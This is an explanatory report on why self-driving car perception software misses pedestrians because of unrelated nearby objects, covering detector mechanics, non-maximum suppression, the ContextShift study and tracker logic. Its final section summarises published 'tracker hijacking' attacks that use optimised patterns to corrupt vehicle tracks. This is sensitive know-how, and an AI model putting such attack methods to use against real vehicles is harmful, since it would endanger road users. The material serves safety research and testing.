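# Context-Induced Detection Failures in Self-Driving Cars: Causes, Testing and Safety Assurance

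## What a context-induced detection failure is

Self-driving cars detect people with software trained on labelled examples, and that software sometimes misses a person in plain view. A context-induced detection failure is a miss caused by something else in the scene that neither covers nor touches the person. In a hypothetical example, a woman stands at the right-hand kerb, thirty metres ahead, in daylight, with nothing in front of her, and the car's software reports a pedestrian there. A delivery van then parks at the left-hand kerb, ten metres from her, and nothing else changes. The van does not hide her, and its shadow falls away from her, but the software now reports the van and no longer reports the woman.

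The van is the unrelated object because its presence changes the detector's result for her but does not affect whether she is visible. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted objects into photographs and found that detectors sometimes missed other objects well clear of the pasted one.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Most driving software works as a chain in which each component passes a simplified result to the next. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, describes the usual order of these components, which widely used platforms such as Autoware and Apollo follow.

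Among a self-driving car's sensors, cameras record colour and texture, LiDAR uses laser light to measure depth and build a 3D map, and radar measures range and speed even in bad weather (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). A camera captures many still images per second, each called a frame.

The detector is the learned component that turns sensor data into a list of objects. Each entry has a box (a rectangle in the image, or a block in 3D space), a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A detector usually proposes far more boxes than there are objects, so engineers choose a confidence threshold and the software discards every box that scores below it. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for detecting people, while *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar,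 2026) uses 0.25 for objects in general. A pedestrian whose box scores 0.4 would count as detected at the 0.25 threshold but as missed at 0.5.

Testers check a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones. The overlap score, or IoU (intersection over union), is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around the woman is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same size, 10 pixels too far left, shares 3,000 pixels with it out of a total of 5,000, for a score of 0.6. At 20 pixels too far left, the score falls to 0.33. Testers commonly require at least 0.5, so the second box does not count as detecting her. A real object that the system does not report is a false negative.

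The tracker then links each object's detections across frames into a single record with an identity and a path. Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go next. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control operates the steering and brakes.

Stratil and colleagues point out that detection errors propagate through tracking and prediction, so a pedestrian the detector misses is also missing from the later stages. Kapse adds that the detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, without the surrounding scene. If the woman has no box, the planner has little else from which to infer that she is there.

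The tracker gives some protection because it can keep an obstacle's record through a short gap in detection. *ADPerf* (2025), a study of performance problems in driving software, describes a tracker that treats an obstacle as gone only after more than a second without a detection. When the obstacle reappeared in that study, the tracker opened a new record with no past positions, the predicted path was poor, and the car replanned so often that it froze. How much a gap matters on the road depends on speed and distance.

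Some cars replace this chain with an end-to-end system, which maps sensor data directly to a planned path or control commands. Stratil and colleagues list Wayve and NVIDIA among the companies that have adopted such systems. An end-to-end system may never output a box for the woman, so a tester would have to infer the miss from how the car drives. The definition below applies most directly to detectors that output a list someone can inspect.

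### One difference between two scenes

A false negative alone doesn't show whether context caused it. Zimmermann and colleagues ran YOLOv8, a common detector, on a standard set of everyday photographs, and it found 64.3% of the labelled people. The rest will include people it would have missed against any background. If a car misses a woman at the kerb, a nearby van may be the reason, or she may be hard to detect anywhere.

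So the definition needs a comparison. Call the street without the van scene A and the street with the van scene B. The failure has occurred when three conditions hold:

- B differs from A only by the unrelated object, which does not cover or touch the pedestrian.
- In A, the system reports a box of the right class that clears the confidence threshold and overlaps the pedestrian well enough.
- In B, it reports no such box.

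The thresholds make this an all-or-nothing test, so it doesn't measure the size of the van's effect. At a threshold of 0.5, a pair counts as a failure if the van lowers the woman's score from 0.52 to 0.48, but not if it lowers her score from 0.95 to 0.55, a drop ten times as large. The first condition also rules out pairs in which the van casts a shadow over her or reflects sunlight onto her coat, because either one changes how she herself looks.

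The failure has two forms. In the same-frame form, the van and the woman are in view together, as in the street above, and a tester compares two images. In the earlier-frame form, the car passed the van two seconds ago and the van is no longer in view. The camera's current frame is the same whether or not there was a van, yet the system detects the woman on one drive and misses her on the other, so a tester has to compare two whole recordings.

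A detector that processes every frame from scratch cannot produce the earlier-frame form by itself, because it gives the same list for the same frame, barring random variation in the software. This form requires the system to carry something over from earlier frames. This report uses "history" for everything the system carries over, whether in the tracker's records or in a memory that the detector has learned to keep.

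### Misses that have other causes

Occlusion is the problem most easily confused with a context-induced detection failure. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV and the car's system detected the child immediately. The company told reporters that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). The child had minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. If Waymo's account is right, the SUV blocked the line of sight and the perception system could not have detected the child sooner.

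Partial occlusion is closer to a borderline case, because another object causes the failure by hiding part of the object to be detected. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that, in tests with a real car, a person standing partly in front of a stop sign delayed its detection. In a run at 25 mph, detection failed in a way the study calls unsafe.

Bad weather and sensor faults degrade the data. Fog makes the woman's outline fainter whether or not a van is there, and a dirty lens blurs both scenes. A pedestrian's own appearance can also defeat a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, moved a test dummy across a track in various clothes, some of them reflective, in front of three 2023 car models with automatic braking. The cars drove at 25 mph under different levels of street lighting, and two of the three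 hit the dummy in most trials, according to Safety+Health. IIHS warns in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothing meant to make people conspicuous to drivers may hide them from these systems. The result in such tests may depend on what the dummy is wearing, whereas a context-induced failure occurs without any change in the pedestrian's clothing.

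Test reports can easily blur these distinctions. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) proposes sorting pedestrian test images into slices, including night, glare, motion blur, dense crowds, distant people and occlusion by vehicles. His prototype assigns an image to the occlusion slice when a person and a vehicle are close together or their boxes overlap. This is a sensible shortcut, but if a detector missed a pedestrian because of a van beside her, the prototype would put the image in the occlusion slice even if she were fully visible. If the van were across the road, none of the slices listed here would record its effect.

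### Why a high average is not reassuring

When this failure happens, the camera works and the detector runs as its developers built it. No part of the car is broken, and the detector outputs a valid list of objects, but one object is missing from it. The planner therefore cannot distinguish an empty stretch of kerb from one where the detector missed a woman. Zimmermann and colleagues describe detectors that "fail silently" in this way, and argue that accuracy on a test set cannot be sufficient evidence for the most demanding safety levels.

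Average scores can also be misleading when comparing detectors. Zlotnikov and colleagues placed objects from ordinary photographs, unchanged, on new natural backgrounds, and the number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227% across five detectors. Average precision, the standard score in the field, combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, and it changed much less. Faster R-CNN, an established design, had the 227% rise in misses but kept 89% of its original average precision on the benchmark's summary measure. Deformable DETR, a newer design, kept only 81%, although its misses rose by just 90%. Ranking the two by how much average precision they kept would therefore make Faster R-CNN seem more robust, even though its misses rose more.

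This experiment is limited evidence about the woman and the van. The percentages are relative to each detector's own baseline, so they do not show which detector misses the most objects. The photographs are not street scenes, and the experiment replaced entire backgrounds, a much larger change than one parked vehicle. The experiment does show that a detector can lose many objects when their surroundings change, while its headline score still looks tolerable.

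Testing each object by itself does not reveal the failure either. The detector finds both the woman and the van when each is alone on an empty street, so both tests pass. The failure occurs only when the two appear together, and often only in a particular arrangement. A test set of 200 pedestrians and 50 street objects needs 250 tests if each one appears alone, but 10,000 if every pedestrian is paired with every object once. Testing each pair in several arrangements would take even more, and position does matter. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted a computer-generated robot at random places on the road in a street image. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes, found the robot in some places and missed it in clusters of others. The experiment moved the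 robot itself rather than an unrelated object, but it shows that a detector that finds an object in one place can miss it elsewhere in the same scene.

### Why detectors use the surroundings at all

A detector often needs more than the pedestrian's own pixels to recognise a pedestrian. At eighty metres a person may appear as a dark upright smudge a few dozen pixels high, and a post or a bin can look the same. The smudge is more likely to be a person if it is on a pavement next to a crossing. The surroundings also help when someone is half hidden behind a parked car, with only their head and shoulders visible above the bonnet. In *Context in object detection*, a review of more than 240 papers, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) call the area immediately around an object its local context and the wider image its global context. They note that local context alone may not be enough for very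 small objects, and they list objects outside their usual context among the field's known difficulties.

Context measurably improved detection even before today's detectors. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) found that methods using context lowered the share of missed pedestrians by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. Some of these methods used the fact that people stand on the ground, and others that people often walk in pairs. Context helps mostly with small targets. In *Finding Tiny Faces* (2016), letting the detector use the area around a face improved accuracy by 18.9% for small faces and by 1.5% for large ones. Even for tiny faces, a region larger than about 300 by 300 pixels made the results worse.

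Results on driving data are more mixed. In *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) added components to a detector so that it could use information about the other candidate objects in a scene when evaluating each one. This raised average precision for small objects from 12.12 to 14.73 on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, but lowered it from 12.03 to 11.19 on Cityscapes, another set of street scenes.

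For half-hidden objects, a small experiment far from any road shows both the benefit and the price. King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, used an existing set of photographs of ten grocery items, partly covered, in different places around one home. Training a separate network for each kind of place raised recall, the share of items found, from about 70% to about 86%. They also tried something simpler, which helped only slightly but has the advantage that anyone can read the arithmetic. It chooses the label *o* that maximises

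P(*o* | box) × P(*o* | scene),

where the first factor is the detector's score for that label and the second is how often the item occurs in that kind of place. In their data, cartons of orange juice made up 21% of the items in the refrigerator and 0% of those in the cupboard. By this formula a carton of orange juice in the cupboard scores zero as orange juice, however clearly the camera shows it. A pedestrian detector has no such table. Whatever it has learned about which things belong together is spread across its weights, where nobody can look up which combinations come out close to zero.

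## How an unrelated object changes the result in a single image

A detector computes the woman's score partly from pixels that are not part of her, so the van can change that score in several ways. Researchers have demonstrated some of these and only proposed others. This research began with 2018 experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which showed the effect before anyone could firmly explain it.

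### Pasting one object into a photograph

Rosenfeld and colleagues picked random pairs of photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with hand-drawn object outlines. They cut an object out of one photograph along its outline and pasted it into the other. They then moved the object across the picture in ten-pixel steps, which produced about a thousand test images from a typical pair.

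"The Elephant in the Room" tested an object detector on a living-room image with an elephant pasted in at different positions. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it did not overlap. The detector stopped detecting a cup and a book at several positions, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

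To measure how common this was, they took 29 images and moved the pasted object in five-pixel steps. At each position they paired the boxes from the original image with boxes of the same class from the edited one, choosing the pairs that gave the most overlap in total. The matching score is

*S* = (sum of the pairs' overlap scores) / max(*N*new − 1, *N*old),

where *N*old and *N*new are the numbers of boxes before and after the edit. The 1 allows for the pasted object's own box. *S* equals 1 if every original box is still in exactly the same place and no other box has appeared. A position counts as affected if *S* falls below a chosen threshold.

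| Share of positions affected, by threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original box | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no original box | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

The bottom row most closely matches the example of the woman and the van. Even when the pasted object covered nothing, it affected 4.5% of positions at a threshold of 0.5 and 22.4% at 0.99. So most, but not all, of the damage in the top row came from the pasted object hiding other objects.

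Neither figure is a miss rate. If the detector reports four objects in the original image, and the pasted object makes one disappear while the other three boxes do not move, *S* is 3/4 and a threshold of 0.5 does not register the loss. A threshold of 0.99 can count a scene as affected even when the detector has found everything in it, because a box 40 pixels wide that shifts sideways by one pixel has an overlap of only 0.95 with its old position. Extra boxes and changed labels also lower *S*.

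Pasted objects may also affect a detector differently from real ones. Cutting and pasting leaves abrupt edges that ordinary photographs lack, and the training data may not have included combinations such as an elephant near a bookshelf. To avoid such unusual pairings, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to new places within the same photograph. Detections still changed in the few examples they show, but the abrupt edges could have caused this.

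### Features that mix neighbouring pixels

Many detectors begin with a convolutional network. Each layer slides a small window, commonly 3×3, over the previous layer's output and computes a set of numbers, called features, at every position. A feature's receptive field is the patch of the original image that can affect it. After one 3×3 layer the patch is 3 pixels wide, and after two it is 5.

Networks also shrink their feature maps, which makes the receptive field grow much faster. Once neighbouring positions on a map are 16 image pixels apart, each further layer widens the receptive field by 2 × 16 = 32 pixels, so ten layers add 320. If the woman's box is 40 pixels wide, the features used to classify her can also depend on the van, the road in between and the shopfront behind her.

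According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a pixel's influence falls with distance from the centre of the receptive field, roughly following a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve, and only a fraction of the theoretical field has real influence. If the curve had a standard deviation of 50 pixels, a pixel 100 pixels from the centre would have 14% of the central pixel's influence, and one 200 pixels away would have 0.03%. Through this mechanism, a van beside the woman should affect her score far more than one across the road, but even a weak influence can change the result if her score is already close to the threshold.

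Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN mix in more of the surroundings. They propose rectangular regions that may contain an object, divide each rectangle into a grid, and keep only the largest value of each feature in each grid cell, a step called pooling. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the rectangles include background because objects are not rectangular. Suppose that in one grid cell near the woman's shoulder, a feature has the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, where the 0.9 comes from her coat and the 0.1 from the pavement beside her. Pooling keeps the 0.9. If the van's influence raises the pavement value to 1.3, pooling keeps the 1.3 and discards the value from her coat.

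An experiment on a single photograph shows mixing of this kind directly. YOLOv3, a fast one-stage detector, labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Rosenfeld and colleagues then changed everything except the cat, in steps:

- They blacked out all the pixels outside the cat's box, and the label stayed "zebra".
- They also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, and the label became "cat".
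- They filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog".

The cat's own pixels stayed the same throughout. The change to "cat" shows that background inside the box affected the result, and the change to "dog" shows that pixels outside the box did too. YOLOv3 takes the final class from one position on a feature map rather than pooling over a rectangle, so the wide receptive field is enough to explain both changes. This is the best demonstrated of the routes, but the evidence is limited to one partly visible cat, with noise in place of a real object. The detector also kept a box on the animal and got only the label wrong. A wrong label on a pedestrian would still count as a miss, since no box of the right class would remain.

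### Attention between distant regions

Transformer detectors connect distant parts of a scene more directly. Their decoder works on a fixed number of queries, often 300 or 900. Each query is a list of numbers that the decoder refines, layer by layer, into one candidate box with class scores. In a step called self-attention, the network computes a weight for every pair of queries and updates each query with a weighted mixture of the others. The weight between two queries can be large even if their objects are far apart in the image.

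Developers rely on this step to remove duplicates. During training, they match each real object to one query and train the rest to report background. *DS-Det* (2025) reports that, as a result, similar queries give one another high attention weights, the matched query's score rises, and the scores of its near-copies fall. A transformer detector therefore learns, by design, to lower one candidate's score because of another.

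This would be a problem if it happened to the wrong candidate. Attention weights normally sum to 1, so a query with no duplicate must still attend to something. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) warn in *MDS-DETR* that a correct query may then attend to unrelated queries, which could distort its prediction. In the final layer of their detector, each query can attend only to queries with higher confidence. A van detected with 0.95 confidence could therefore affect the prediction for a woman detected with 0.60, but not the reverse. The researchers add a dummy token to absorb the spare attention.

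Lee and colleagues give this as a reason for their design, not as a failure they measured. The two queries are certainly connected, but that does not establish that a van's query ever pushes a pedestrian below the threshold through this connection. For now, this route is a plausible explanation.

### Chain reactions in non-maximum suppression

Detectors that do not remove duplicate boxes through attention often use a fixed procedure called non-maximum suppression (NMS). The usual version, described in *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and Chellappa, 2017), sorts the boxes by score, keeps the highest-scoring one, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

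In *Accelerating Non-Maximum Suppression*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2024) give an exact rule for which boxes non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps. Box *v* can suppress box *u* only if *v* has the higher score and the two overlap by more than the NMS threshold. NMS keeps *u* if and only if it keeps none of the boxes that can suppress *u*. A box that NMS has already deleted cannot delete others, which makes chain reactions possible.

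In this example, a man and a woman stand close together, each with an accurate box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. The detector has also produced a stray pedestrian box halfway between them. The left edges of the three boxes are at 0, 14 and 28 pixels. The stray box overlaps each accurate box by 26/54, or 0.48, while the two accurate boxes overlap each other by only 12/68, or 0.18. The NMS threshold is 0.45. A van then pulls up on the side of the man away from the woman and hides his shoulder, so his score drops from 0.90 to 0.75. The van doesn't cover or touch the woman.

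| Box | Score without van | Result | Score with van | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.90 | kept | 0.75 | deleted by the stray box |
| Stray | 0.80 | deleted by the man's box | 0.80 | kept |
| Woman | 0.70 | kept | 0.70 | deleted by the stray box |

Without the van, the detector keeps the man's box, deletes the stray box that overlaps it, and keeps the woman's box. Adding the van gives the stray box the highest score, so the detector deletes the man's and the woman's boxes instead, even though the woman's score is still 0.70. The stray box overlaps her true position by 0.48, just short of the 0.5 that testers commonly require, so she counts as missed.

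Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested such chains as a partial explanation for changes far from their pasted object. The NMS rule allows these chains but limits their effect, because for every box it deletes, it keeps another that overlaps it by more than the threshold. In the example, the planner still receives a pedestrian box, 14 pixels from the woman's actual position. NMS alone cannot make an occupied kerb appear empty, though the surviving box may have the wrong class if the software compares boxes across classes.

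Chains also tend to be short. One box can affect another only through an unbroken path of overlapping boxes, and most boxes in a linked group predict the same object. On COCO, Si and colleagues found that more than half of the linked groups had fewer than 5 boxes and more than three-quarters had fewer than 10. Overlapping boxes will usually not connect a van to a woman standing alone across the road. The danger is greater in a crowd, where people's boxes overlap.

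Bodla and colleagues propose a variant of the procedure that lowers a neighbouring box's score according to the amount of overlap, instead of deleting the box. If the variant multiplied the score by one minus the overlap, the stray box would reduce the woman's score from 0.70 to about 0.36, and she would still be missing from the output at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

### Learned co-occurrence

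Receptive fields and attention bring information about the van into the score for the woman, and the weights learned in training determine whether that information raises or lowers the score. Because surroundings often help to identify an object, training strengthens links between things that usually appear together.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, measured how much a network's output for one object can depend on another object in the image. They erased one object at a time from a photograph, filled the hole with plausible background, and compared the network's output before and after. One test used a classifier, which only predicts whether an object is somewhere in the picture. The classifier should give a higher "keyboard" score to an image with the keyboard but no monitor than to one with the monitor but no keyboard. In one case, it gave 1.99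 to the image with the keyboard and 4.67 to the image without it.

Across all classes, the classifier made this kind of error in 34% of cases. For computer mice, the rate was above 90%, even though its average precision on mice was 0.88. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reveal this dependence because mice usually appear in them with the same surrounding objects.

The driving-related result comes from a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. Erasing a car noticeably changed how well the network labelled the road in 21% of cases and the pavement in 22%. Some changes appeared far from the erased object. The inpainting used to fill the gap could have caused the errors, but Shetty and colleagues argue against this because bad inpainting should have disturbed everything, and only particular pairs of classes showed strong effects.

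Unedited photographs showed a similar effect. The overlap score between the network's pavement labels and the true labels was 0.67 on images with cars and 0.40 on images without them. Part of that gap may come from other differences between the two sets of images.

These tests show that learned co-occurrence affects classification and segmentation, but the network did worse when a familiar object was absent, whereas the van causes a miss by being present. Learned co-occurrence could also cause that kind of miss if a network has learned that people rarely stand in certain places relative to vans, but tests that erase helpful objects do not show that this happens.

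### ContextShift: the same object on a new background

The most thorough test of detectors is ContextShift, which Zlotnikov and colleagues published in June 2026. In their main experiment, described earlier, they placed objects from COCO photographs on new backgrounds and tested five detectors: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLO26M, and three transformer designs (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE).

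They wanted to vary how well the object and the background go together, so they needed a number for it. They ran a separate detector over about 1.8 million scene photographs in 365 categories and recorded which kinds of object appeared in which kinds of place. From these counts they calculated normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(*o*, *p*) = log₂[*P*(*o*, *p*) / (*P*(*o*) *P*(*p*))] / (−log₂ *P*(*o*, *p*)).

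*P*(*o*) is the share of images that contain the object, *P*(*p*) is the share that show the place, and *P*(*o*, *p*) is the share with both. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of images contain people, 1% show a crossing, and 0.8% show a crossing with people. The pair would appear in 0.2% of images by chance, so it is four times as common as expected, and the score is 2/6.97, or about 0.29. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the object and place are unrelated. In the real data, pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

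The simplest version of the test used 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object, and showed each object on 30 backgrounds ranging from poor to good matches. A second version used 4,952 photographs, many with several objects, and scored one randomly chosen object in each.

| Detector | Misses, one-object images | False positives, one-object images | Misses, multi-object test |
|---|---|---|---|
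| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | +72% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | +51% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | +24% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | +57% |
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | +27% |

After a 227% rise in misses, a detector that missed 10 of every 100 objects in the original photographs would miss about 33. False positives, or detections of objects that are not there, fell in every case. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this drop in both correct and false detections prediction suppression. If the new backgrounds had simply made the detectors more error-prone, false positives should have risen along with the misses.

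#### Missing boxes rather than low scores

A detector can miss an object by scoring its box too low or by producing no box there. Lowering the score threshold can recover the object only in the first case. To separate the two cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted an object as having a candidate if any box with a score of at least 0.01 overlapped it by 0.5 or more.

On the worst-matching fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5%. For objects with a candidate on both the old and new backgrounds, the average score fell by only 3.3%. On the middle fifth, the share fell by 3.6% and scores rose slightly. On the best-matching fifth, the share fell by 9.9% and scores by 0.6%. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 recovered some of the lost objects, but many stayed missing.

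This is good evidence that most of the missing boxes do not score just below the threshold, but it is weaker evidence about what happens inside the network. The average score covers only objects that kept a candidate. A transformer detector also outputs a box for every query, so an object "without a candidate" may have a well-placed box with a score of 0.005. Whether or not such a box exists, no practical threshold would recover the object.

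The pattern was also less clear on artificial backgrounds. With blurry noise behind the objects, the number of candidates fell by 8.4% and scores fell by 6.3%, so both kinds of loss contributed.

#### Checks on the pasting, and on unedited photographs

The pasting itself could have caused the misses, as it could have in 2018. The standard procedure softened each object's edges, blurred the object slightly and adjusted its brightness by up to 15%, so the object did change a little. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test with five settings, from a raw cut-and-paste to heavy smoothing. The size of the effect varied, but the relationship between compatibility and misses kept the same shape.

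The researchers also tested the detectors on unedited photographs. They labelled the scene in each of 4,952 COCO images and sorted about 36,000 objects into five equal groups by how well each object suited its scene. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the worst-matching group than in the middle group, and 8% to 23% more in the best-matching group. Pasting cannot explain these differences because the photographs were unedited. But the groups contain different objects, and those in unusual scenes may also be smaller or more often partly hidden. The edited images largely avoid this problem because the object stays nearly the same, though they are somewhat less realistic. Since the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

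Surprisingly, detectors also did worse in the most suitable scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn to associate an object with specific lighting, sizes and positions in its usual surroundings, so a pasted object that breaks those patterns is harder to detect. They did not test this explanation separately.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which backgrounds go into the average. When the raw frequency of an object and a scene occurring together replaced NPMI, misses rose by 19% for Faster R-CNN and 23% for RF-DETR, but fell by 2% to 15% for the other three detectors. The 227% figure is the high end of one test and shouldn't be used as a general estimate of how often surroundings cause misses.

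#### What it can say about a street

ContextShift replaces backgrounds and rotates, resizes or moves objects within their own photographs, but it never adds an object to a traffic scene. Zlotnikov and colleagues filtered the new backgrounds so that they contained no detectable objects, so their main experiment has no equivalent of the van. The 30 classes in the one-object test include giraffes and laptops as well as people, cars and traffic lights, and the headline figures are averages over all of them.

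Their test of moving an object within its own photograph is closer to a small change in a scene, and its effects were mild. The change in misses of the moved object ranged from almost none for YOLO26M to a 41% rise for Faster R-CNN. Across all objects in the picture, misses rose by between 2% and 8%. This count includes the moved object, so it does not show how many other objects the detectors stopped detecting.

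ContextShift does not report how often a parked vehicle causes a detector to miss a pedestrian. Moving one object had only a mild effect, which is a reason to expect that rate to be well below the figures for a complete change of background.

### Narrowing down the cause

Comparing the five detectors rules out NMS, pooling over proposed rectangles, and attention between queries as the general cause of these misses. Four of the detectors, YOLO26M and the three transformer designs, use neither NMS nor such pooling, but their misses still rose. Faster R-CNN has no queries, and its misses rose the most.

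In all five, information from a wide area reaches each prediction, and training on ordinary photographs determines what the network does with it. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already proposed that the mixing of features probably caused most of what they saw. Learned co-occurrence is also consistent with the evidence. When Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M with some altered images included, it missed fewer objects even in ordinary photographs. This argument by elimination applies to changed backgrounds, but an added van could still affect the result through NMS in a dense crowd or through attention in a transformer.

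An engineer could find out how the van caused a particular failure by intervening inside the detector. Given a pair of images in which the detector misses the woman only when the van is present, the engineer could set the attention weight from her query to the van's to zero and run the detector again. If her box came back, the van had suppressed it through attention. If it didn't, the engineer could switch off NMS and check whether NMS had been deleting her box.

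## How an object seen earlier can affect a later detection

Once the car has passed the van, the van can affect detection of the woman only through the tracker's records or the detector's learned memory. Engineers can read the records and wrote the rules for them. Training determined how the detector uses its memory, which consists of long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret directly.

### How a tracker starts, updates and deletes a record

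*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the tracking loop most common in driving software. For every new frame, the tracker predicts the position of each object it is already tracking, usually with a Kalman filter, which estimates position and velocity from noisy measurements. If a cyclist's box has been moving right at 8 pixels per frame, the filter predicts that the next box will be 8 pixels further right. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that stores seven numbers for each object: two for the centre of its box, one each for the box's size and shape, and three for how fast the centre and size are changing.

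The next step is association. The tracker compares its predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes, most often by overlap score, and picks the set of pairs that fits best overall. Boxes that overlap too little stay unmatched. Some trackers, such as Deep SORT, also compare what the objects look like.

A matched detection then corrects the record. In simplified form, the correction along one axis is

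new position = prediction + *k* × (detection − prediction),

where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger the more the filter trusts the detector. If the prediction is 100 pixels and the detection is 110, a *k* of 0.8 gives 108 and a *k* of 0.1 gives 101. Engineers set *k* indirectly, through a parameter for how noisy the detections are. The filter corrects the velocity in a similar way.

The tracker creates a record only after the detector has found the object in a set number of consecutive frames, so that a single false box does not become an obstacle. It deletes the record only after a set number of frames without a match, so that a short gap in detection does not erase a real person. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set the first number to 0.2 times the frame rate and the second to twice the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, the tracker would create a record after 6 hits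 (0.2 seconds) and delete it after 60 missed frames (2 seconds). They note that real deployments usually use smaller numbers.

These rules protect a person who already has a record much better than one who has just come into view. Suppose the detector finds the woman in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames. The expected number of frames until it has found her six times in a row is

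(1 − *p*⁶) / ((1 − *p*) *p*⁶).

For *p* = 0.95 this is about 7 frames, or 0.24 seconds. If a van across the road lowers *p* to 0.7, the wait becomes 25 frames, or 0.83 seconds, and at 0.5 it is 126 frames, more than 4 seconds. Once a record of her exists, the chance of 60 misses in a row at *p* = 0.5 is about one in a billion billion. Real misses tend to come in runs because consecutive frames look alike, so these figures are not forecasts, but they suggest that an unrelated object in the same frame does most harm just after someone appears.

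### A departed cyclist's record: an illustration

A record kept after its object has gone can also interfere with another person's record. In this invented example, the tracker uses the settings above and matches two boxes if their overlap score is at least 0.3. A cyclist crosses the view from left to right at 8 pixels per frame and turns into a side street. The tracker keeps the cyclist's record and continues moving its predicted box to the right. One second later, after 30 missed frames, the woman steps out of a doorway and stands still just ahead of the predicted box. The cyclist has already gone and never covered or touched her.

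Both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the filter gives its own predictions so much weight that new detections hardly change them.

| Frame since she appeared | Position of the cyclist's predicted box | Overlap score with her box | What the tracker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 pixels to her left | 0.43 | Matches her to the cyclist's record |
| 2 | 8 pixels to her left | 0.67 | Matches her to the cyclist's record |
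| 3 | On top of her box | 1.00 | Matches her to the cyclist's record |
| 4 | 8 pixels to her right | 0.67 | Matches her to the cyclist's record |
| 5 | 16 pixels to her right | 0.43 | Matches her to the cyclist's record |
| 6 | 24 pixels to her right | 0.25 | Finds no match and counts her first hit |
| 11 | 64 pixels to her right | 0 | Counts her sixth hit and starts her record |

Without the cyclist, the tracker would have started her record at frame 6. From frame 6 to frame 10, the system therefore has a record of her only on the drive without the cyclist, although the detector found her in every frame on both drives. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres during this delay of five frames, or 0.17 seconds. Her detections also reset the missed-frame counter of the cyclist's record, so the tracker can keep this phantom cyclist for another two seconds.

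If the filter gave more weight to the detector, the leftover record would slow down and stay on the woman. The planner would then have an obstacle in the right place, but labelled "cyclist" and, for a few frames, with too high a speed. A tracker that matches only boxes of the same class would avoid this mix-up, but it could still match her to a record left by a departed pedestrian. Comparing appearance as well as position would also help. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured how often this happens by accident.

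### Tracker hijacking

The experimental evidence that a few bad frames can have lasting effects on a tracker comes from deliberate attacks. Jia and colleagues took 20 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of driving videos, and digitally added an optimised pattern to the back of one vehicle in each. The resulting false detections gave the vehicle's record a wrong velocity. When the attack stopped, the detector found the vehicle again, but the new box no longer matched the record. The vehicle was then missing from the tracker's output until it had enough new detections, which takes 0.2 seconds at the recommended settings. The displaced record could remain for 2 seconds. Jia and colleagues call this attack "tracker hijacking".

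On average, the detector had to be wrong in only two or three consecutive frames for the attack to succeed. Three frames were enough in nearly every clip, and a single frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. Jia and colleagues also reproduced an earlier attack that only hid the vehicle from the detector. That attack was certain to succeed only if it worked in all 60 frames of the deletion period, and they knew of no attack that reliable.

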